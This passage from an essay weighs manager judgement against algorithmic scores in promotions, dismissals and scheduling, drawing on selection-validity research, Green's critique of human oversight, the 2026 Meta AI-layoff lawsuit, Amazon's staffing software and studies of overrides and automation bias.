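Performance is a difficult target too, because employers often measure it by supervisors' ratings. Some of the error in these ratings is random, which makes every method look less accurate than it is. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which ratings have a reliability of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Two methods with true validities of 0.39 and 0.32 would then appear to have validities of 0.30 and 0.25. Random error therefore tends to make the rule's advantage look smaller than it is.

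Systematic error is a much bigger problem. If supervisors overrate fast workers and overlook those who coach, a rule that predicted their ratings perfectly would still choose the wrong senior. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The insurer would have to decide what it wants from a senior and find a better way to measure it, perhaps by how well the newcomers a senior trains later perform. I think this is the strongest objection to letting a rule decide, because the insurer can't learn from a validity figure whether the rule predicts the right thing.

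Psychologists have also revised many of the validity figures on which employers base their rules. Researchers can usually observe job performance only among the people an employer hires, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants. This can make a test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the figures upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier adjustments were systematically too large. It concluded that selection procedures remain useful but that their validities are "considerably lower than previously thought". A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the revised figures as often quite different from the old ones. Some other psychologists think the revision leaves out adjustments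 that the data need.

The revision doesn't remove the gap between rules and holistic judgement, because Kuncel and colleagues had too little data to make this adjustment, so it didn't inflate their figures of 0.44 and 0.28. The revision does weaken their claim that the true gap is probably larger, which relied partly on the same kind of adjustment.

*Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor, ahead of cognitive ability. An employer that took its weights from the older research and relied mainly on cognitive tests may therefore have given interviews too little weight. In a structured interview, people ask set questions and score the answers, so using the revised figures gives human ratings more weight in the rule.

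## The case that a manager's approval is not enough protection

Setty trusts Helen's judgement and Meehl trusted a tested rule, but a third group of critics worries about employers that have neither, because they bought a poor tool and left a busy manager to check it. Suppose the insurer sends a regional director 40 recommended dismissals at one o'clock and wants her decisions by four, which gives her four and a half minutes for each. If she approves all 40, the insurer can truthfully say that a human decided every case, but the employees are hardly safer than if the software had dismissed them automatically.

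These critics object to treating a human decision as the main safeguard, not to having a human decide. Relying on that safeguard is tempting because it is so easy to promise.

### A check that may not work

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human review is not enough protection when public agencies use algorithms. He objects that people can't do the job that oversight policies give them. He also argues that when an agency promises that an official will review an algorithm's output, people worry less about whether the algorithm is any good. If the review doesn't reliably prevent harm, the policy has reduced scrutiny without making anyone safer. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before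 they adopt it.

Even a careful manager may be unable to spot an unfair score. Suppose the insurer's readiness score takes five points off anyone who works part time, for no good reason. Helen has one part-timer, who scores 70, and she can't tell whether that 70 is fair. An analyst at head office with the scores of 400 part-timers could find the deduction in an afternoon. More time would help Helen look into Irene's disputed claims, but it wouldn't show her a fault that appears only across many teams. She may also miss faults she could have seen. Psychologists have run experiments on how readily people defer to a recommendation.

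Green's second objection can hold even if managers do some good. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 people decisions a year and gets 80 wrong. A new tool would get 100 wrong, so the insurer would normally turn it down. But the seller promises that managers will review every result, and this persuades the insurer to buy it. The managers correct 30 of the tool's mistakes but also overturn 20 results that were right, which leaves 90 mistakes. They have improved on the tool, but the insurer now makes ten more mistakes a year than it did before.

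If the managers had corrected 60 mistakes instead of 30, the total would have fallen to 60 and the purchase would have been a good one. Green allows that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise between the benefits and risks of algorithms, so his case depends on evidence that oversight usually fails. His case also concerns governments, which owe the public an account of how they use their power. A weak review can falsely reassure a private employer just as much, but outsiders have less chance to demand that the employer justify the tool.

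### Blame without control

Setty's idea that someone should own each decision is much less attractive if that person couldn't control the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She argues that people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what the system did.

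Her term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design.

Suppose Helen approves Irene's dismissal because of a low score, and it later turns out that the system counted family leave as weeks without output. When Irene complains, the personnel director points out that Helen had the final say, and the seller points out, as Workday does in the lawsuit against it, that its customers make the decisions. Both are correct, but Helen couldn't see how the score treated leave, and the people who could have fixed it escape blame.

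Unlike a crash, an unfair dismissal may look like any other and go unnoticed. This makes things worse for Irene because nobody may try to find out who was at fault. Helen probably faces less risk than an operator does after a crash, since the employer usually has to answer in court for what its managers do. Elish's argument also does not excuse a manager who had the leave dates in front of her and signed anyway. It supports matching blame to control, which the insurer could do by giving Helen more control or by holding the people who chose the score responsible for it.

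### The Meta layoffs

Workers at Meta are trying to find out who chose them for dismissal. In April 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It told the affected workers in May, and 26 of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* describes the case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

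The workers allege that Meta used internal AI systems to score, rank and select staff. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists these systems, which include Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents. The list also includes a productivity score based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email, and dashboards that tracked how many tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) each person used. The workers also allege that AI tools contributed to their performance reviews.

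All 26 workers suing Meta had taken protected leave, many of them to have or care for a child. They say their scores fell because Meta kept the systems running while they were away. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, they argue in the complaint that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave.

Suppose the insurer's score is the average number of claims closed per week over 26 weeks, and Irene is on leave for ten of them. She closes 24 claims in each week she works, but her average is 24 × 16 ÷ 26, or about 15. A colleague who closes 18 a week and takes no leave ranks above her. A manager who has to dismiss one of them, and who sees only the two averages, could decide honestly and still dismiss Irene because she took leave.

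The workers seem to share Setty's faith in managers. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) reports their complaint that Meta didn't draw up its list through "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". But one worker says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected. If that is true, at least one manager knew that leave would count against an employee and used that knowledge to discourage him from taking it.

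Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department, told the court in a written declaration that business leaders, not AI, made all the selections. She said they applied neutral criteria, namely job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She also said Meta selected none of the 26 because of leave or disability.

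Both sides could be partly right. Doan's list includes performance ratings, and the workers say those ratings depended partly on how much AI people used. A leader who picked the lowest-rated person on a team would have made the decision, even if the rating was low because a score fell during leave. But all 26 workers came together to sue over leave, so the fact that they had all taken it doesn't establish whether Meta selected people like them more often than others.

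On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs with a temporary restraining order, but he didn't decide who was right. He found that the workers had raised "serious questions" but hadn't shown that they were likely to win. He said of the workers that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Reuters, 2026, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part*).

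The workers also had to show harm that nobody could repair later. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, they named five kinds, and Judge Orrick held that money or similar relief could make up for four of them, including lost health insurance and unvested shares. The fifth was loss of immigration status. Four of the workers held visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, and he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected those four workers.

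The workers had also asked for a longer-lasting injunction, on which Orrick had yet to rule. Meta argued in August that the injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get it. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far hadn't persuaded Orrick that the workers would probably win, and that he thought arbitration was a better place for their claims.

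In arbitration, a private arbitrator settles the dispute instead of a court. The workers agreed to arbitration when they joined Meta, and each must bring a claim alone. They can ask the arbitrator for an independent audit of the layoffs. Black (2026) reports in *Wave of the Future* that Orrick wrote in his July order that the parties would need to exchange evidence in arbitration to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. But the proceedings are confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer who spoke to Reuters, said that even a worker who proved that a system discriminated "left and right" couldn't share the finding with other employees. Another worker would have to prove the discrimination again.

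### Records that could show who decided

Audacy reports that the workers have asked the court to make Meta preserve all its data. Some records would be much more useful than either side's statements so far.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Every saved version of the layoff list | Whether the first names came from a system or a person, and how many names people later changed |
| Logs of who opened the scores, and when | Whether leaders saw the scores before they chose |
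| The method behind each performance rating | Whether activity or AI use counted, and how weeks of leave affected the result |
| Notes from the time of the choice | Whether leaders had their own reasons before anyone sued |
| Selection rates for similar staff with and without recent leave | Whether taking leave went with a higher risk of dismissal |

If a system had proposed 8,000 names and leaders had changed only 60, they might have rubber-stamped the list, or they might have examined it and mostly agreed. An arbitrator would have to read the notes and logs alongside those numbers to help determine which happened. If the logs showed that no leader ever opened a score, the workers could still be right about the ratings.

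The selection rates matter to the workers' claim of disparate impact. Under this American doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a group, such as women, and the job doesn't require it. The workers might therefore win their case against Meta even if people made every choice.

Managers can play an even smaller part than they allegedly did at Meta. In another case from 2026, an AI system running a shop recommended dismissing a worker, and people carried out the dismissal. A human stood between the recommendation and the worker, as the principle requires. But if the system also supervised the work and kept the records, they would have had little to check its recommendation against unless they asked the worker or colleagues what had happened.

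### Protection that doesn't depend on the manager

Critics who think Helen's review is too weak want other people to protect Irene, preferably before Helen sees a score. They would first want proof that the tool is fit for its purpose. The insurer could test the score against how its past promotions turned out, and check whether people lost points for taking leave or working part time. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note on the Meta case, urges employers to ask what their neutral metrics actually measure. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* reports that the workers also allege the company failed to test its systems for bias as California and New York City rules require. A test like this can show that the score takes five points from part-timers. It is less useful if the seller runs it on its own product, or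 if the job changes and nobody repeats it.

Critics also want to ban some uses outright. If the insurer may not use keystroke counts in dismissals, nobody has to rely on Helen to ignore them. The European Union already bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It is hard to decide how much to ban, because an employer that can't count keystrokes might count messages instead, while a broad ban could remove evidence that would have helped someone like Irene.

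Collective bargaining would give workers' representatives a part in the discussions that the Meta workers were left out of. A union, or a works council elected by the staff, could question the insurer before it bought the tool. It could also compare scores across teams, which Helen can't do, and object without any one worker risking her job. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. But many workplaces have no such body, and representatives might accept a score that suits most of their members but hurts the few who take long leave.

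Finally, Irene could appeal to someone outside Helen's line of command who can see the data and reverse the decision. Arbitration at Meta offers some of this, but in secret. The insurer could do better by correcting a fault for everyone once one appeal exposes it. Appeals still come late, and only people who suspect a mistake will make them. A reviewer with 40 appeals and three hours would be in the same position as the regional director.

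People who want Helen to decide can reasonably reply that an employer can adopt all of these measures and still leave the decision with her, since none of them settles the choice between Tom and Irene. Legislators can also combine safeguards, and human review is one part of bills such as California's SB 947.

Green's argument still holds despite this reply, because he objects to relying on human review to make a bad tool acceptable. The remaining question is whether the insurer should use a tool that it would reject if nobody were going to correct it. It usually shouldn't use such a tool to recommend dismissals, since the regional director may approve whatever the tool recommends. The same test would be too strict for a rough estimate of who might leave, which could be useful to Helen as one piece of evidence even though nobody should act on it alone.

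Adding safeguards can also make each one weaker. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss checks less when she expects good proposals, and a certificate that the tool had passed its tests would give Helen the same reason to check less. Suppose she used to catch 30 of the tool's 100 mistakes. After testing, the tool makes only 40, but Helen now catches 15% of them instead of 30%. The insurer ends up with 34 mistakes, down from 70 but more than the 28 it would have had if she had stayed as careful.

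She would still have something to contribute, because Irene's work with the two newcomers isn't in the insurer's data and an auditor who tested only the score would have no reason to ask about it.

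## Do managers know something the system does not?

Helen's knowledge of Irene improves decisions only if Helen uses it well. When she departs from a recommendation, she must be right often enough to make up for the times she is wrong.

### How good an override has to be

Suppose the system gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases, such as whether a claims handler is ready for promotion, and 70 of its answers are right. Helen overrides 20 of them. With only two possible answers, each override either turns a mistake into a correct decision or turns a correct decision into a mistake. If Helen overrides *n* answers and the system was wrong in a share *q* of them, she adds *nq* correct decisions and removes *n*(1 − *q*), for a net change of *n*(2*q* − 1).

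| Overrides in which the system was wrong | Change in correct decisions | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | −8 | 62 |
| 8 of 20 | −4 | 66 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 70 |
| 14 of 20 | +8 | 78 |

If Helen had picked her 20 cases at random, the system would have been wrong in about 6 of them, because it is wrong 30% of the time. If it was wrong in 8, she did better than chance and probably does know something. But the insurer still ends up with 66 correct decisions instead of 70, so her private information can be real and still too weak to act on.

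The more accurate the system is, the fewer of its answers a manager can override and still improve the results. If it were right in 90 of 100 cases, Helen couldn't improve the results with 20 overrides, because even if she caught all ten mistakes, she would also overturn ten correct answers.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that wrongly dismissing someone does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping someone on. When the system recommends a dismissal, Helen should override it if she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. She might make more mistakes in total that way but do less harm.

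Employers rarely know *q*. If Helen promotes Irene, nobody finds out how Tom would have done in the job. Economists have therefore looked for settings where managers make the same kind of choice thousands of times.

### A job test in 15 firms

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test covering their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. The company that sold the test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later performance. About half were green and a fifth were red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colour but let them hire the person they preferred.

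The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, after adjusting for the location, the month and the local job market. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. That matters to these employers because the median worker left after only 99 days, several weeks of which could be paid training.

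The economists then measured how often recruiters went against the test. They counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant ahead of a green one, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one, from the same pool. A pool consisted of the applicants one recruiter was considering at one location in one month.

Suppose a recruiter has two jobs to fill from three green applicants and two yellow ones, and hires one of each. She has chosen one yellow applicant over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, the most possible in this pool. Her exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%. The average across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%. Dividing by the maximum makes the comparison fairer to recruiters who had few green applicants to choose from.

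Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. The test also lengthened tenure less at locations where recruiters overrode it more. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

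Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over one month and hired later. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than that red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. The evidence against recruiters' judgement is therefore clearest when they overrode the test's lowest mark, and weaker for closer calls like Helen's choice between an 81 and a 74.

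Recruiters might have knowingly accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers. Six of the firms had figures on output per hour, covering about a quarter of all hires. In those figures, recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive people.

### How far the result reaches

Recruiters were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways. For example, a recruiter who ignores the test might also oversell the job, and then all her hires, including the greens, would leave early. Comparing applicants from the same pool helps, but only for passed-over applicants who were still available later.

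The researchers also couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned a recruiter down and she then hired a yellow one, she would seem to have made an exception even though she had no green applicants left. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

Even if the result is right, recruiters may still have known something useful. In the economists' model, a recruiter makes more exceptions if she has better information, but also if she is biased or mistaken. The finding implies that bias and mistakes outweighed whatever the recruiters knew. Some recruiters may have had valuable information, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could be bad in their case.

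The result is much harder to apply to Helen. These recruiters knew applicants from a CV and an interview, and generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Each person did a single task alone, so it hardly mattered whether they coached newcomers or got on with colleagues. Tenure is also a poor measure of what the insurer wants from a senior, since someone may stay because nobody else will hire her.

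Hoffman and colleagues say that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, and that managers who see people at work have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs. Kuncel's analysis of hiring and admissions has a similar limit.

### People who have worked together

Researchers have less evidence about managers who have known their staff for years. Much of it concerns whether these managers' judgements contain useful information, which is easier to establish than whether the managers should make the final decision.

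*Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2020) examines the performance records of a Scandinavian service firm, where supervisors differed widely in how they rated people of similar quality. Some supervisors may have been more lenient, in which case a high rating would reflect the supervisor as much as the worker. Some may also have managed their people better, so that the same worker performed better under them.

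Suppose Helen's team has an average rating of 75 and Marcus's has 65, although the two teams are equally able. If Helen is lenient, the insurer should take ten points off her ratings before comparing people across the teams. If she trains people better than Marcus does, her team has earned the extra ten points, and taking them away would penalise Irene for having a good manager.

CCP's *Supervisors and performance systems* (2017), a research brief on the study, reports that supervisors' grading habits plausibly reflect real differences in productivity. It therefore advises caution about a forced curve, which requires every supervisor to give the same spread of grades and could make it harder for them to improve their people's work. It suggests training supervisors to rate fairly and leaving them some flexibility.

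This is good news for Helen, since unusually high ratings from her needn't mean that she is soft. But it doesn't show that she can tell which of her own people would make the better senior. And if Irene does well partly because Helen manages her well, Irene may lose some of that advantage if she is promoted into Marcus's team.

Employees also learn about their managers by working with them. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and Steven Tadelis in a high-skilled workplace, where employees' opinions of their managers were correlated with hard outcomes. The insurer could likewise check Helen's view of Irene by asking the two newcomers, who know better than anyone whether Irene taught them well.

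An expert can see what the data miss by examining someone's work, even without having known the person for years. Another study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, by Li and Agha, found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals had useful information about the proposals' quality that wasn't in CVs or other numerical measures. The reviewers were reading work they were trained to judge. Likewise, an experienced claims handler from another office could learn a good deal about Irene's work by reading ten of her disputed files, without ever meeting her.

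### Changing the schedule

Work schedules offer a more direct test of managers' knowledge, because software often drafts the schedule and a manager then changes it. Assigning someone to a shift is a people decision, though a much smaller one than a promotion, and managers do it often enough for researchers to compare results with and without their changes.

*Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) includes a study with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo of how shop managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. It is therefore hard to treat every override as a failure to follow good advice. But some overrides could help while the average one does harm, as in Helen's 20 cases, so an employer would still need to find out which ones help.

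A scheduling tool can easily overlook how changing people's shifts affects their attendance. Suppose a tool moves some of a shop's staff hours from Tuesday to Saturday because it expects more customers then. The new schedule fits the forecast better, but a student who had planned around working on Tuesday turns up late on Saturday or doesn't come. A chapter of Kwon's dissertation argues that inconsistent schedules may match staff to demand more closely but can increase lateness and absence.

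*Doing Well by Doing Good* reports a randomised experiment at 28 Gap stores in and around San Francisco and Chicago. More consistent and predictable schedules, along with other changes that gave staff adequate hours and more control, raised productivity by 5.1%. A manager who had kept the student on Tuesdays might therefore have been right to resist the software. Yet Gap got this benefit by changing scheduling practices across its stores. Once an employer understands what its managers know, it can sometimes put that knowledge into the system, and managers then have less reason to override it.

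Other knowledge is harder to turn into a rule. *Rapport in Organizations* uses records from a fast-food chain in Colombia and treats filling shifts to meet changing demand as one of a manager's main responsibilities. Because managers need workers' cooperation to do this, the paper examines whether they find it harder when they and their workers are of different genders. A manager who knows that Ana will cover a late shift if he asks her himself has a relationship with her as well as information about her. She might refuse if the software sent the same request.

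Amazon's managers recently disagreed with the company over this kind of knowledge. Amazon is testing software that decides where people should work in its warehouses. In July 2026, HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reported that managers were overriding the software's recommendations and asking engineers to turn it off, citing internal documents and messages obtained by Business Insider. Managers complained that the software moved people away when package flow dropped for a few minutes, took them out of critical areas, and sometimes left them with nothing to do while different systems caught up with each other. Many thought a warehouse changed too quickly for the recommendations to work, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

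One manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was 1.90 metres tall and weighed 113 kilos, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was 67, just over a metre and a half tall and under 45 kilos. A manager can see a difference like this that a staffing formula may leave out, but the example also shows why an employer might worry about managers' knowledge. The manager had evidence if he had watched them both do the job, but only a stereotype if he was going by her age and build. A woman of 67 could reasonably object to losing an assignment because of that stereotype.

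The managers also had their own interests. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, reports that some wanted to keep more people in their areas than the software recommended, either to protect output or because they thought they needed them. Amazon's documents describe overstaffed sites and managers who altered time records to hide hours. A manager who keeps extra people may know that a rush is coming or may just want an easier shift.

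Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations weren't enough and made enforcement their aim for 2026. They argued that the company couldn't properly measure an algorithm's accuracy while managers could override it. They have a point, since when a manager overrides a recommendation, no one can see what it would have achieved. But if every manager had to obey, Amazon couldn't see what the overrides were worth either. It could learn both by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers change them on the rest.

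Amazon disputes the account. A spokesperson said that the company was testing the tools at only a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the material came from an early planning document that didn't reflect how the system works now. Neither the managers nor Amazon gave figures on how shifts went after an override, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the managers or the system was right more often.

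Workers may not side with either the manager or the system. Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon warehouses and describe how workers react to managers' interventions as well as to the productivity rates the company imposes. A manager may override the software to spare a worker or to push her harder.

### Knowledge mixed with other motives

Managers can know their staff well and still let personal preferences sway them, sometimes without noticing. Hoffman and colleagues cite a case study of elite professional firms, where shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on who got hired. They also cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read people.

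Working together can make favouritism worse. Helen has had lunch with Irene for three years and knows about her sick parent. She knows much less about Tom, who eats at his desk, and she may never have asked why his year went as it did. Perhaps he closed 31 claims a week while going through a divorce. If Helen adjusts Irene's figures for her circumstances and leaves Tom's unchanged, the comparison will be unfair even if every fact she uses is true.

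Leniency causes a different problem. A manager who gives everyone 90 avoids some difficult conversations, but her ratings no longer help anyone choose between two people. If other managers use the whole scale, her team also gets an undeserved advantage in any comparison across the firm.

A manager's interests can even lead her to hold back the people she values most, which is called talent hoarding. Suppose the senior post is in another office. Irene trains Helen's newcomers and takes the claims nobody else wants, so Helen would lose a great deal if Irene left. Helen therefore has a reason to rate Irene as "not quite ready" and send Tom instead. This is a particular problem for the case for managers, because the better Helen understands Irene's value, the more reason she has to keep her. The Amazon managers who held on to spare staff seem to have had a similar motive, although they were protecting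 their headcount rather than blocking anyone's career.

The insurer can deal with hoarding partly by letting people apply for posts without their manager's approval and having someone outside the team decide. The person who knows Irene best would then give evidence about her without controlling the result. Google's promotion committees separated the roles this way.

Even overrides that involve no favouritism may have little to do with private information. Studies of stock and pricing decisions, whose results are easier to measure, suggest other causes. At Zara, most managers were more likely to depart from a pricing tool when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Business School. With less time for each case, they presumably knew less about it. When Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their choices, those who had overridden the tool most began to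 follow it more.

In a talk abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022), researchers describe a "compliance trap" in how managers of car-parts stores order stock. Managers followed the algorithm more when demand was hard to forecast, which is when it was least precise and their own judgement was most useful. When the task looked easy, they relied on themselves, and overriding the algorithm did the most harm. If people decisions follow the same pattern, Helen would confidently overrule an accurate score in a simple case and defer to an inaccurate one in a confusing case. But selling car parts and promoting people are different enough that the insurer would have to check this against its own records.

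Managers may do better if they contribute their knowledge earlier. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large experiment at a spare-parts chain. When merchants could change the forecasts that went into an ordering algorithm, profits were 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) similarly proposes that buyers at a car-parts retailer choose the products and leave the algorithm to divide the stock among shops.

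Helen would do this by correcting the record of Irene's claims before the system calculated a score, much as Kuncel and colleagues suggest using experts' ratings within a rule. She would have to say how many claims were in dispute and how much longer those took, and someone could check her answer. An override lets her rank the person who scored 74 above the person who scored 81 without providing that information.

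### What richer data can replace

Much of what Helen knows is private only because nobody wrote it down in a form the system could use. Older systems mostly counted things, but a language model can read, so the insurer could give it all of Irene's claim files and ask how difficult each one was. The model could also search her messages for the questions the two newcomers asked her and assess how fully she answered. If the model did this well, the insurer would have most of Helen's case for Irene and could assess Tom in the same way.

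Ordinary records can contain more local knowledge than employers expect. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*. They argue that scheduling records can show which problems, such as short rest periods or uneven notice of shifts, best predict departures at each site. A good shop manager might have known that her staff hated closing late and opening early the next day. With enough records, head office can find this out too, even at shops where the manager never noticed.

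As the system is given more information, Helen's overrides can become harmful even if her judgement doesn't get worse. In the earlier example of 100 cases, she overrode the system in 20 and raised the number of correct decisions from 70 to 78. Suppose she has no views of her own in the other 80. The insurer then adds data on claim difficulty, which corrects 15 of the system's 30 mistakes and introduces no new ones. Ten of those corrections are in cases where Helen was already right, so its recommendations now match hers there. She still disagrees with the system in ten cases, but it is wrong in only four of them. If she overrides all ten, 83 decisions will be right, compared with 85 if she follows the system.

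An employer therefore can't measure the value of managers' overrides once and rely on the answer for years. Most of the research on overrides also predates systems that can read a year of someone's work. None of the studies of hiring, ratings or schedules described here compares such a system with a manager who has known the person for years, so they don't show how much of the gap it would close. Tech Policy Press complains more broadly that the effects of workplace AI remain largely unmeasured, even though more than two-thirds of American workers in one survey reported some form of digital monitoring and nearly 40% said algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules.

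Giving a system more data doesn't guarantee that it will use the relevant facts. Meta's systems allegedly made no allowance for leave, although an employer that grants leave already has the dates on file. A manager who remembered the leave would only be making up for a badly designed score.

Monitoring also changes what people write. If Irene learns that helpful messages count towards promotion, she may answer the newcomers in writing when it would be quicker to walk over to their desks. Tom may start sending advice that nobody needs. The insurer would then perhaps know less about who helps, because the messages would partly reflect how staff write when they are being scored.

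The system would still lack some of Helen's knowledge even if staff behaved naturally. Irene may have calmed a furious customer over the phone, or stopped a newcomer from making an expensive mistake. The better she did this, the less there would be to record. Helen may also know from watching people's faces in meetings that the team would accept Irene as senior but resent Tom. She could be wrong, and since nothing was written down, it would be hard for anyone to correct her.

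Other facts are missing because they are about the future. Tom may have told Helen that he would take the post for a year and then move abroad. A system could record this if she typed it in, but Tom may have told her on the understanding that she wouldn't.

Irene's sick parent raises the same difficulty. A system that reads her email could probably infer why she travelled so much in the summer, and might even allow for it more consistently than Helen does. But Irene chose to tell Helen, not the insurer. If she comes to expect anything she says to end up in a score, she may stop telling Helen too, and then Helen won't know why her summer was difficult and the system will have no record of it.

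## Do managers go on judging once they have seen a recommendation?

Helen's knowledge of the disputed claims can change the decision only if she still uses it after reading "Tom 81, Irene 74". Researchers have run several experiments on how AI changes recruiters' judgements of applicants, but they know much less about how it changes managers' judgements of their own staff.

### How a score changes a judgement

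A score can influence Helen even if she doesn't trust it. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the UN.

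A readiness score contains information, so it should affect Helen's judgment a little. But she can easily count the same evidence twice. She already knew that Tom closes more claims. If his score of 81 mostly reflects those claims, it gives her almost no new information and should hardly affect her choice.

A score also gives the manager a reason to look less closely, as with Aghion and Tirole's busy boss. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* applies a similar model to recruiters. A recruiter can either follow the AI or study the candidate herself, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and the effort of studying takes away 0.2, leaving her with 0.8. She then studies a candidate only when the AI's recommendation has less than an 80% chance of being right. If she has 100 candidates and each recommendation has a 70% chance, she studies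 them all and gets all 100 right. If a better AI raises the chance to 85%, she follows it every time and gets 85 right. Both choices are sensible for her, but her employer gets worse decisions with the better AI.

In this model, trusting the AI too little never makes a recruiter's decisions worse, because studying a candidate always gives the right answer. Real recruiters sometimes misjudge the candidates they study, so too little trust can also do harm.

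Helen might also follow the score to avoid blame. If she promotes Tom and he does badly, she can say that she followed the analysis. If she promotes Irene and Irene does badly, her director will ask why she ignored it. Suppose the second mistake would damage Helen's standing three times as much as the first. To protect herself, she should propose Irene only if she is more than 75% sure that Irene is the better choice. The insurer would want her to do so whenever she is more than 50% sure. If she is between 50% and 75% sure, she proposes Tom even though the score hasn't changed her belief that Irene is better.

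All three pressures can produce automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Recruiters may share this attitude. In a 2022 study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, cited in Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI.

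One firm can easily have both problems. Helen may approve dismissals she has no time to check, then reject the one recommendation about somebody she likes. The car-parts store managers described earlier followed their algorithm on hard cases and ignored it on easy ones. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding that people are less likely to rely too much on AI when a task is easy.

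An average override rate can hide differences between managers. If Helen never overrides the system and Marcus overrides it 40% of the time, the insurer will see an average of 20%, which looks healthy. Even their individual rates wouldn't show whether either manager is judging well. Helen may be following good advice and Marcus may be correcting bad advice, so the insurer also has to check whether their decisions were right.

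### Recruiters with better and worse AI

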